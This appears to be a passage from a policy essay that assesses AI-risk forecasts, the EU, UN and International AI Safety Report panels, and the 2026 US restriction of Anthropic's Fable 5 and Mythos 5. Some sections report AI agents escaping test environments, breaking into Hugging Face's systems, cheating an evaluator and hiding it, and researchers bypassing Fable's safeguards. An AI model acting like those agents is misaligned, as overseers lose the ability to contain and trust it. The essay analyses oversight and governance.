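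Field found that the least worried specialists knew least about AI safety research. Nearly two-thirds of the sample had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. He suggests explaining these ideas better. That might help, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so their worry could have led them to the research. Safety researchers knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Only about ten took part, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the work, so their averages could easily change with a larger sample.

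### Who counts as an expert

Of the 277 experts who answered LEAP's second survey, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks. This mix suits questions about jobs or regulation, but fewer than half of the experts were from computer science or industry. In the 2022 tournament, about four in ten specialists had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with about one in ten superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement in which many people regard AI as a leading threat to humanity, so some of the gap between the two groups' forecasts may reflect who signed up.

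The choice of which experts to survey can also affect how optimistic experts appear. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33% of AI practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term effects, while the Pew Research Center's 2025 figure for experts was 56%. In both surveys, experts were more hopeful than the public.

Low response rates make selection bias worse. Suppose 30% of researchers are worried about AI, and 15% of the worried ones answer a survey about its dangers, but only 8% of the rest do. The overall response rate would be about 10%, as in Field's survey, but about 45% of the answers would come from worried people. AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring, but nobody can check whether the people who didn't reply held different opinions.

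People's opinions about AI affect whether they work at a frontier company. Those who think AI is mostly hype have little reason to join, and those who think it will probably kill everyone may refuse to. Owning shares then gives employees a reason to talk up progress. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s suspicion that some of the grandest claims have "at least one eye on marketing". Surveys could ask about employers, shares and funding and publish the answers separately for each group, as Field did for jobs. Saeri and colleagues published their experts' answers only in aggregate, which makes it easier for experts to speak freely but prevents readers from comparing groups.

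### What a minister can do with the numbers

Several well-known researchers gave much higher estimates in late 2026 than the panels did. Forbes Australia reported in November that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In September, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. The table also includes an older estimate by Dario Amodei, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes as a 25% chance of human extinction, but he told Axios that things might go "really, really badly".

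| Who | Event | By when | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 (median) | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 (median) | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2050 | 2% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Human extinction | Within a decade | Above 10% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | 25% |
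| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | Within three years | "High" |

Averaging these estimates would be meaningless because they describe different events over different periods. The individuals also aren't a representative sample of any group, since newspapers report striking estimates more often than dull ones. Christiano's prediction has the advantage of an early date, but nobody will be able to score it because it doesn't include a number.

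Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect slower effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society. They want institutional reform and more effort to make society resilient. They disagree with Christiano mostly about what happens after a model becomes capable, so another record benchmark score would do little to settle the disagreement.

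A minister doesn't always need to settle which estimate is right. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 800 million people, so the LEAP experts' 0.3% chance by 2030 implies 2.4 million expected deaths. A safeguard that removed a hundredth of that risk would save 24,000 lives on average. If it cost $10 billion, that would be about $400,000 per life, which is less than governments often pay to save one. Anyone who puts the chance at 0.3% or higher should therefore support it. The case would fail if the true chance were one in a million, but Ord and colleagues' argument about flawed reasoning makes such a low figure hard to defend. It would also fail if the safeguard didn't work, which may be the more important doubt.

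The exact probability matters much more for an expensive measure, such as halting development for years, which would also delay the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* mentions more than a million fewer deaths from disease if progress is rapid. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% and someone who puts it at 10% could reasonably disagree about a halt, and no track record shows which of them to believe.

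Ministers could get more useful advice by asking advisers how a particular rule would change the risk. They could also test advisers on related questions that will have answers within a year or two, as Cooke suggests. An adviser who expects an AI takeover might predict how often models will evade monitoring in tests, or how many companies will let models run their own research unsupervised.

The wording of such questions needs checking before anyone acts on the answers. LEAP once asked its members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, and the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But a forecaster who is sure that 23% of the panel will say so is also sure that most of it won't. After readers noticed the error, the institute corrected both the report and *Introducing LEAP*.

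## The UN, EU and international expert panels on AI

Surveys collect individual opinions from hundreds of experts, while three international bodies ask smaller groups for a joint view. The EU's AI Act Scientific Panel helps officials enforce the act. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarises research for all UN member states. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023, covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, is a member of the EU panel, co-chairs the UN panel and chairs the report.

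| | EU panel | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 members | 40 members | More than 100 contributors |
| Who chooses them | The European Commission, after an open call | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The chair's team picks the writers, and governments nominate an advisory panel |
| Who settles what it says | For an alert, a majority of members | The members, by "broad consensus" | The chair and the writers |
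| Formal powers | Can issue alerts and ask for company data | None | None |
| Main output by November 2026 | Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic | A preliminary report and one brief | Two full editions and some shorter updates |

### The EU panel's two powers

Under *Article 68* of the EU AI Act, the Scientific Panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. Members serve renewable two-year terms, and at least four-fifths must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. The panel has 60 members, which leaves 12 places for everyone else, including the Americans and Britons who have done much of the research on frontier models. The Commission has filled 11 of those places.

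During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their interests and any relevant interests of close family, and the Commission publishes the declarations. Former employees of AI providers can join, and two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. The regulation doesn't mention shares, though members would presumably have to declare them. On American drug committees, members who owned part of a company tended to vote in its favour, so it would have been sensible to ban members from owning shares in AI providers.

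The panel's stronger power is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a model may pose a concrete risk across the EU or that it is capable enough to fall under the act's stricter rules. Members can start work on an alert without waiting for the AI Office to ask, but a majority of all members, 31 of 60, must support it. Once the AI Office has all the information it wants, it has two weeks to decide what to do. It can demand documents from the company, test the model, or require the company to reduce the risk, if necessary by withdrawing the model. It can also close the alert, and the regulation does not require it to explain why, whereas the American reactor safety committee normally gets a written reply.

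A majority vote is an odd way to decide whether to warn someone. Suppose 24 members think a model has a 30% chance of causing serious harm, the other 36 think the chance is 1%, and each votes for an alert only if their own estimate is above 10%. The alert fails by 24 votes to 36, even though the panel's average estimate, 12.6%, is above the threshold. Conversely, if 31 members say 11% and 29 say 0.1%, the alert passes with an average below 6%. A majority rule does protect companies from alarms raised by a small faction, but the panel could keep the rule and still send the AI Office its members' individual probabilities, including when a vote fails.

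The second power is to ask for company data. The member leading a task, called the rapporteur, needs the backing of a third of the panel (20 members). The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the data and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is justified, and it must give reasons if it refuses. If it agrees, the Commission can order the company to hand over the documents. The AI Office can still withhold them from the panel if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality.

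Even when a request succeeds, only the rapporteur and the two members helping with the task may read the documents. If the panel issued an alert based on them, at least 28 of the 31 votes needed would come from members who had not read them. Secrecy is reasonable, since the documents might describe how to get round a model's safeguards. But the rule makes the rest of the panel depend on three colleagues, so agreement among the other members would add little support for the alert.

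The AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre also run the panel's secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and has to agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission appoints the chair on the members' recommendation and chooses who works on each task. So the AI Office receives the panel's advice, helps to run the panel and decides what data the panel can see. This makes it likely that someone will read the advice, but it would be a problem if the panel ever needed to say that the AI Office was enforcing the law badly.

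### The EU panel's first six months

The Commission appointed the members in June 2026. That summer, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped companies' test environments. In the best-known case, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats such incidents as the AI Act's first real test.

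The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. According to the European Commission, it also discussed models that help to improve themselves and whether people can still monitor what models are doing. The panel then suggested questions for the AI Office to ask OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result.

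The panel first met in person on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that members were still working out the scope of their first projects, on testing models, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The Commission's accounts mention no qualified alert or request for data by the panel.

The panel is less than six months old, and helping to question two of the leading AI companies is a good start. But it did this through the AI Office's powers, and the Commission doesn't say which questions came from the panel or whether officials dropped any. The panel's two formal powers matter most when it disagrees with the AI Office, and there is no sign yet that it has.

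### How the UN panel came about

The General Assembly created the UN panel by consensus in August 2025, through resolution 79/325. But in February 2026 the Assembly was divided over appointing the 40 members, approving them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members were chosen through an open call that drew more than 2,600 applications, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. They serve for three years, and no country has more than two members.

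Unlike the EU, the UN does not bar people who work for AI companies from its panel. Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology firm. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names two of them, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. The four bring knowledge that few academics have, and are too few of the 40 members to control the text. But the UN requires members only to disclose their interests, and it had published no declarations when the panel's first report came out.

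Governments argued more about their own influence over the panel than about companies' influence. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN, says they wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The resulting resolution gives few details about how the panel should work, so its members have had to write their own rules. Governments also didn't want to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, because UN agencies compete for work on AI. The office now coordinates the secretariat anyway, but according to the FAQ, it does not direct the scientific work and the UN does not approve the findings.

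### The argument over the UN panel's first report

The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report warns that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. It also lists questions the panel thinks research can't yet answer, including how much AI would help someone deliberately start a pandemic, how it will affect jobs, and whether existing rules work.

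A week later Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed criticism so far, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They say they have no evidence that anyone has captured the panel, but they object that readers can't check. The report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor whose money comes from the technology industry, but doesn't say how much each gave or on what conditions. It also includes no declarations of members' interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes such declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps individual forms confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish every member's declaration and also to set up such a committee, with rules for recusal. The committee is probably the more useful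 of the two, because people adjust badly for a conflict of interest when they are merely told about it.

They also say the report smooths over disagreement, though the panel's mandate is to record where scientists disagree as well as where they agree. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) states that members give the findings their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably "unilateral" should be "unanimous"), so readers can't tell whether one member or fifteen objected to a given finding. The findings are also vague about probability. According to the summary, the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and "may" could mean a probability of 1% or 60%. Adopting the IPCC's scale of likelihood terms, with the numbers printed beside them, would be an easy improvement.

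The third criticism is that the report relies on evidence from developers and groups close to them for its claims about what AI can do, even though it warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. This criticism is partly unfair. One of Tucker and colleagues' examples is the estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. METR, which is not a developer, produced the best-known estimates of this kind, though it needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. The panel also can't run its own tests, because its mandate is to review existing research. But it could easily say beside each important claim who produced the evidence and whether anyone else had checked it.

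One of the five critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism is harder to dismiss as hostility to the idea of a panel.

### Funders and the September brief

Questions about the panel's interests arose again in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, for Byline Times, that the panel had close ties to donors who had helped finance the AI companies it assesses. According to the report, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" after the newspaper's investigation.

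It isn't obvious which way such ties would push the panel. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio helps to run, started in 2025 with money from donors including Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic and could gain financially if governments trusted the company, but he has also spent years funding research on the dangers of AI and has long-standing views that would favour strict rules. Still, the UN had told the public that disclosure would keep the panel impartial, and it is awkward for a newspaper to raise the matter before the panel has published any declarations.

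Four days before Ahmed's article, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first short brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on the Hugging Face incident. The brief describes how the agents got around network restrictions, communicated across test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. It says that stopping these agents doesn't prove people could stop more capable ones, and it declines to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. It lists practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, without recommending any.

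Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief blames the model for OpenAI's failures. In their view, OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal and weak limits, and the agents did what anyone should have expected. They would put more weight on making companies pay for the damage. They also object to reading the agents' written reasoning as though it revealed human motives.

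The panel partly anticipated this. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, and the graver concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. The two explanations are compatible, since poor security could explain how the agents got out and training could explain why they tried. But they point to different remedies, and a minister who read only the brief's title would think mainly of training.

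The critics have a better case on the choice of subject. In July the panel named several likely topics for its briefs, including the environment, child safety and whether governance rules work. The first brief was instead about loss of control, which is Bengio's main concern. The panel had reserved the right to take up pressing issues as they arose, and this incident was pressing. But the panel has not published a method for choosing topics, so outsiders cannot tell how much the co-chair's interests influenced the decision.

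The panel's leaders also speak more freely than the panel does in its reports. Its mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. But in the July press release of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the other co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, said the risks of the present course were "too high". That is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and the panel has no special authority to make it. In Pielke's terms, Ressa was acting as an advocate, although the panel tries to act as an arbiter in its report.

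### A report led by its chair

The International AI Safety Report handles disagreement differently, because nobody has to vote on the text. Bengio, the chair, drafts it with a writing team. About 30 governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate an advisory panel, which comments on drafts, as does a group of senior advisers. Bengio and the writers have the final say. A government can object to a sentence but, unlike with an IPCC summary, can't remove it.

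The 2026 edition, published that February, mostly records disagreement by describing it. It says that experts differ widely on how likely we are to lose control of AI, with some finding it implausible and others thinking it likely enough to deserve serious attention. On jobs, it reports that some economists expect new work to replace what AI takes over, while others expect lower employment and wages. This tells a minister more than a statement that everyone could agree to. But the writers decide which disagreements to mention and how to describe each side. The report doesn't say how many of its contributors hold each view, and it includes no signed dissents.

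The report also depends heavily on its chair, Bengio. Kahl (2026) found in *One Expert, Many Seats* that in April 2025 the British government planned to give a £720,000 contract, without competition, to Mila, the Quebec research institute Bengio founded. The first reason it gave was his position as chair of the report. Bengio has also joined the advisory board of a British research programme that funds a project he leads. Kahl, who writes a personal newsletter, reports no wrongdoing but argues that officials may manage each role properly without anyone checking how the roles fit together. The same concern applies across the three panels, since no one is responsible for reviewing all of Bengio's positions together.

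The overlap affects the evidence too. The UN report cites the Safety Report, and both describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must act before the evidence is clear or risk acting too late. If the two reports and the EU panel all reached the same conclusion, a minister might count that as three expert bodies in agreement. But if their errors had a correlation of 0.6, the three would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent bodies, by the formula for correlated experts.

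### Speed, review and governments

All three bodies are much faster than the IPCC, which takes years to produce each assessment. The UN panel needed about four months for its preliminary report and about two for its brief on the summer's incident. The Safety Report appears roughly once a year, and its team issued two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025. The EU panel may have to advise within weeks.

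They save much of this time on review. The UN panel describes its preliminary report as a basis for wider consultation with outside experts, so most of that consultation comes after publication. Oweke notes that the briefs get less scrutiny than the annual reports. This is a reasonable trade because AI changes so fast, and a perfectly reviewed description of outdated models would be of little use. But lighter review makes corrections more important. The UN panel published its September brief as an unedited advance version and promises to keep earlier versions available when it posts new ones. If it also explained each change, readers would learn how often its first drafts are wrong.

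Governments also have less control over these texts than over the IPCC's summaries. This has probably made the texts franker and certainly made them quicker to produce, but it also makes them easier to ignore. The UN report estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and says that American and Chinese companies develop nearly all the leading models. The United States voted against appointing the UN panel, and *TIME* reported that it declined to back the 2026 Safety Report. Giving the United States a veto over the wording might have won its support, but the reports could have lost their most useful passages.

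The two global bodies are probably most useful to governments that can't assess frontier models themselves, which is most governments, according to the UN report. When the Assembly appointed the UN panel, Secretary-General António Guterres said it would let countries engage "on an equal footing" (Euronews, 2026). That seems optimistic, because a small country can learn from a report what a model can do but gains no influence over whether a company releases it. The EU panel mainly advises one institution, but that institution can compel companies to answer.

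### Other ways to reach a consensus

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that the UN panel have one advisory council of companies and another of civil society groups, and that no working group include more than three experts tied to industry. The EU has a similar body, the Advisory Forum, which includes both companies and campaigners. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the chair and vice-chair of the EU's Scientific Panel took part in the forum's meeting on 16 November. The forum lets the panel's experts learn from companies without giving company employees a vote on the findings.

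Another proposal is to adopt findings by a supermajority and publish the dissents. If the UN panel required the support of three-quarters of its 40 members, a finding would need 30 votes, and 11 members could block it. The four technology company employees couldn't block a finding by themselves, and neither could a single member under government pressure. Readers would learn whether the vote was 39 to 1 or 30 to 10, and why the minority disagreed. Writers might still weaken a sentence to win the thirtieth vote, but dissenters could then point this out. Experts are often reluctant to disagree in public, so publishing the count and the reasons without the names might work better.

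A research conference could also run the process. Large machine learning conferences already recruit thousands of reviewers, and no government appoints those reviewers. A conference could ask participants to assign probabilities to a set of precise statements before and after a debate, then publish the spread. But AI companies sponsor these conferences and employ many attendees. Participants would also be better at judging what a model can do than how criminals or hospitals will respond to it, so organisers would have to invite people from other fields.

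The US National Institutes of Health held similar conferences on medical treatments from 1977 to 2013. At each one, a panel of people with no stake in the treatment heard the evidence in public and wrote a statement within days. A 1987 study of the programme found that the statements reached a fair number of doctors but mostly failed to change how they practised. An AI conference might face the same difficulty, because no minister or regulator would be waiting for its answer.

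Governments are also discussing a body that would do more than summarise research. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway are leading a call for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed the call, and the EU supports it despite American resistance. Such a body could add its own evidence if companies had to report incidents to it, whereas the existing panels mostly learn about an incident after a company has chosen to disclose it. But if the countries where the largest AI companies are based don't join, the body would probably have to rely on the same voluntary disclosures.

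## Advice inside the US and UK governments in 2026

The international panels need months to agree on a report, but on 12 June 2026 the US government restricted two of the world's most capable AI models about a day after a chief executive gave a warning by phone. No advisory committee took part. A few documents record the actions of the government and Anthropic, the models' developer, but nearly everything known about the advice behind the decision comes from anonymous officials and company insiders.

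### Amazon's warning

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it to defend software.

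That week, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way round some of Fable's safeguards and told the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what happened next, relying on two unnamed people familiar with Amazon. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

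Another unnamed person told Politico that Amazon was instead answering the administration's request for feedback. If that is right, officials were already looking for problems with the model. Bessent was an odd person to receive a technical warning because, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, he does not directly oversee AI testing. He had led the response to an earlier Mythos model because he feared attacks on banks.

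Amazon's stake in Anthropic makes its warning somewhat more believable, because an investor normally loses money when a company has to withdraw its best product. But Jassy may not have expected the warning to lead to a withdrawal. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials, but does not name them. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* adds that these companies had found a workaround too. The findings would be strong evidence if all six companies had tested the model separately, but the five other calls would add very little if those companies had only heard about Amazon's result. Some of the five may also compete with Anthropic.

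On Friday morning Bessent met the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and other senior officials. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) lists the people who then joined at least one of three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The list includes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, his under secretary for export controls and several White House aides. Nobody on it worked for the National Security Agency (NSA) or for CAISI, the government's testing centre, though the list may be incomplete.

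Anthropic's side says the government called at about 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. These accounts are compatible, because Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., more than two and a half hours after the 90-minute deadline. The letter barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

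### Whether anyone checked the warning

A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had run Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt it had "proof". But The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), reprinted from *The New York Times*, cites people familiar with the matter who said that NSA officials were not involved in Friday's decision. It also reports that the Commerce Department's own testing of Fable had revealed no significant concerns. According to Herrera and Nolan, *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

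All of this could be true. Someone at the NSA may have read Amazon's report and agreed that the bypass worked, without having any say in the response. That would be a fairly weak check, particularly from an agency that already wanted controls. It also can't be confirmed from the documents, because Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not give details of the security concern.

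The record is just as thin on several other points:

| Question | Named people and company statements | Unnamed people |
|---|---|---|
| Did the government accept the launch beforehand? | Anthropic says it had explicit approval | Officials say Anthropic knew a bypass was possible and went ahead anyway |
| Did Amodei refuse to fix the problem? | David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, wrote that "Dario refused" | People close to Anthropic say it never refused |
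| Did earlier disputes affect the decision? | Sacks denied any link to Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon | Officials say they had already lost trust in the company |

The first row comes from Axios's *They screwed us* (2026), which takes its title from an official's complaint about Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports Sacks's denial. He had already left his White House post, so he was repeating what others had told him about the calls.

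Even a careful check that the bypass worked would not have been enough, because officials also needed to know whether it gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic said on 12 June that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. It later reported that all eight other models it tried, some of them much weaker, could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report.

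Anthropic had an obvious interest in this answer, but several outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that nearly 80 security executives and experts asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions and to use an open, scientific process in future. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". *The New York Times* reported that some people on the government's side of the discussions thought Amazon's document was misleading for the same reason.

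The officials' best reply is that the model behind Fable's safeguards was unusually dangerous, so even a small gap in them deserved attention. One official told Axios that other companies' models did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Fox Business reported that the workaround unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. Anthropic denied this and said nobody had found a way to unlock a wide range of those abilities. The open letter does not settle the point, because its signatories could judge what Amazon had demonstrated but not what a more persistent attacker might have found next.

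Acting first and checking afterwards can also be reasonable. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model online for a week would be 20 times as bad as withdrawing a harmless one for a week. Officials should then withdraw any model they think has more than about a 5% chance of being dangerous, and a credible report from a major investor could justify an estimate that high. But officials who act on so little evidence have to seek more immediately. Anthropic published its first comparison with other models on the day of the order. The NSA or CAISI could probably have repeated that comparison within a few days, but the controls lasted 18 days.

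### How the models came back

The government brought in more technical expertise once the models were offline. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. An unnamed US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that CAISI and the NSA judged the company's first changes inadequate and made it do more. Agency heads then gradually approved the result. The official also said that the government had run its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention. This account does not establish whether any of those tests came before the order.

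Anthropic describes the testing differently. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, it may still have wanted the gap closed, but it is hard to see why the gap justified an emergency order. The public can't check either account against CAISI's own words, because it has only summaries from an anonymous official and from Anthropic, the company that CAISI was testing.

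The US government let some US organisations have Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. Reuters saw his letter to Anthropic. According to Sobhan's summary in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

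OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a transparent procedure based on technical facts. It also began drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. One of the four criteria is how far the bypass takes a user beyond what existing tools can do, the point officials and Anthropic had argued about on 12 June. Such a scale would have been useful that day, but companies that sell or invest in AI models should not be the only ones to write it.

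### An order that bypassed the testing centre

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the restrictions, but its voluntary scheme gave nobody the power to recall a model. Lutnick instead used export-control law, which treats giving a foreigner access to a technology as sending it abroad. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not written those powers with publicly available AI services in mind.

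The executive order also gave CAISI a minor role. It made the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA responsible for the classified test of hacking ability. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The NSA therefore probably has most of the technical knowledge, and its director also decides when to share results with developers and researchers. The Federation of American Scientists says the order sets no public criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and wants CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to publish some.

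CAISI seemed better placed in May. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the centre had just signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. But on 9 June, the day Fable came out, *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of models. The story described this as a pause while the government carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

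In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's cybersecurity expertise and wanted the agency to work with CAISI. He argued that open findings help American researchers, and that CAISI had warned businesses about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek by publishing its tests.

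Despite the pause, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute released a joint assessment in July of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna cited this assessment but complained that CAISI no longer publishes findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The government was apparently still willing to publish some unflattering results about a Chinese company, but readers who see only those results cannot tell whether American models would have done better.

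### Who runs the testing centre

In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce changed the purpose of the US AI Safety Institute. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the institute would become the "pro-innovation, pro-science" CAISI. In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, but dropped him almost immediately.

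Khanna's letter says that Burns was ousted four days into the job and that many believe the administration's hostility to Anthropic was the reason. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites sources who said Burns was still completing the hiring process when the department picked someone else. A spokesman confirmed on the record that the new choice was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office, and praised his scientific leadership, but did not explain why Burns was dropped.

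A tie to Anthropic would have been a legitimate concern, because Burns might have had to recuse himself from anything involving his former employer. That included the Fable case two months later, perhaps the most important test the centre had been asked to help with. But a deputy could have handled matters involving Anthropic, and the EU accepted two former OpenAI employees on its panel.

Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic in June and resigned in July after about three months. One passage in Khanna's letter says that he resigned, while another cites reports that the White House had pushed him out. NIST director Arvind Raman took over as acting head.

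In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The centre was by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The three would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official said the move was needed because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

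The two former officials in the Associated Press article carried by ABC News in November described a looser, informal arrangement. The two articles probably concern the same change, and their sources worked on different sides of it, so the basic claim is fairly credible. Formality also matters, because with a written reporting line Congress at least knows whom to question.

Closeness to the White House could have helped on Friday 12 June, because someone from the centre on that day's calls could have asked how Fable compared with other models. But the staff would work beside people whose policies their results might embarrass, and they would find it hard to protest if someone softened those results. Churchill's friend Frederick Lindemann had excellent access, and it did not improve his estimates. The centre could have both access and some independence if its staff briefed the White House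 directly and then published a version within a set time, removing only the dangerous details.

### The Super Intelligence Force

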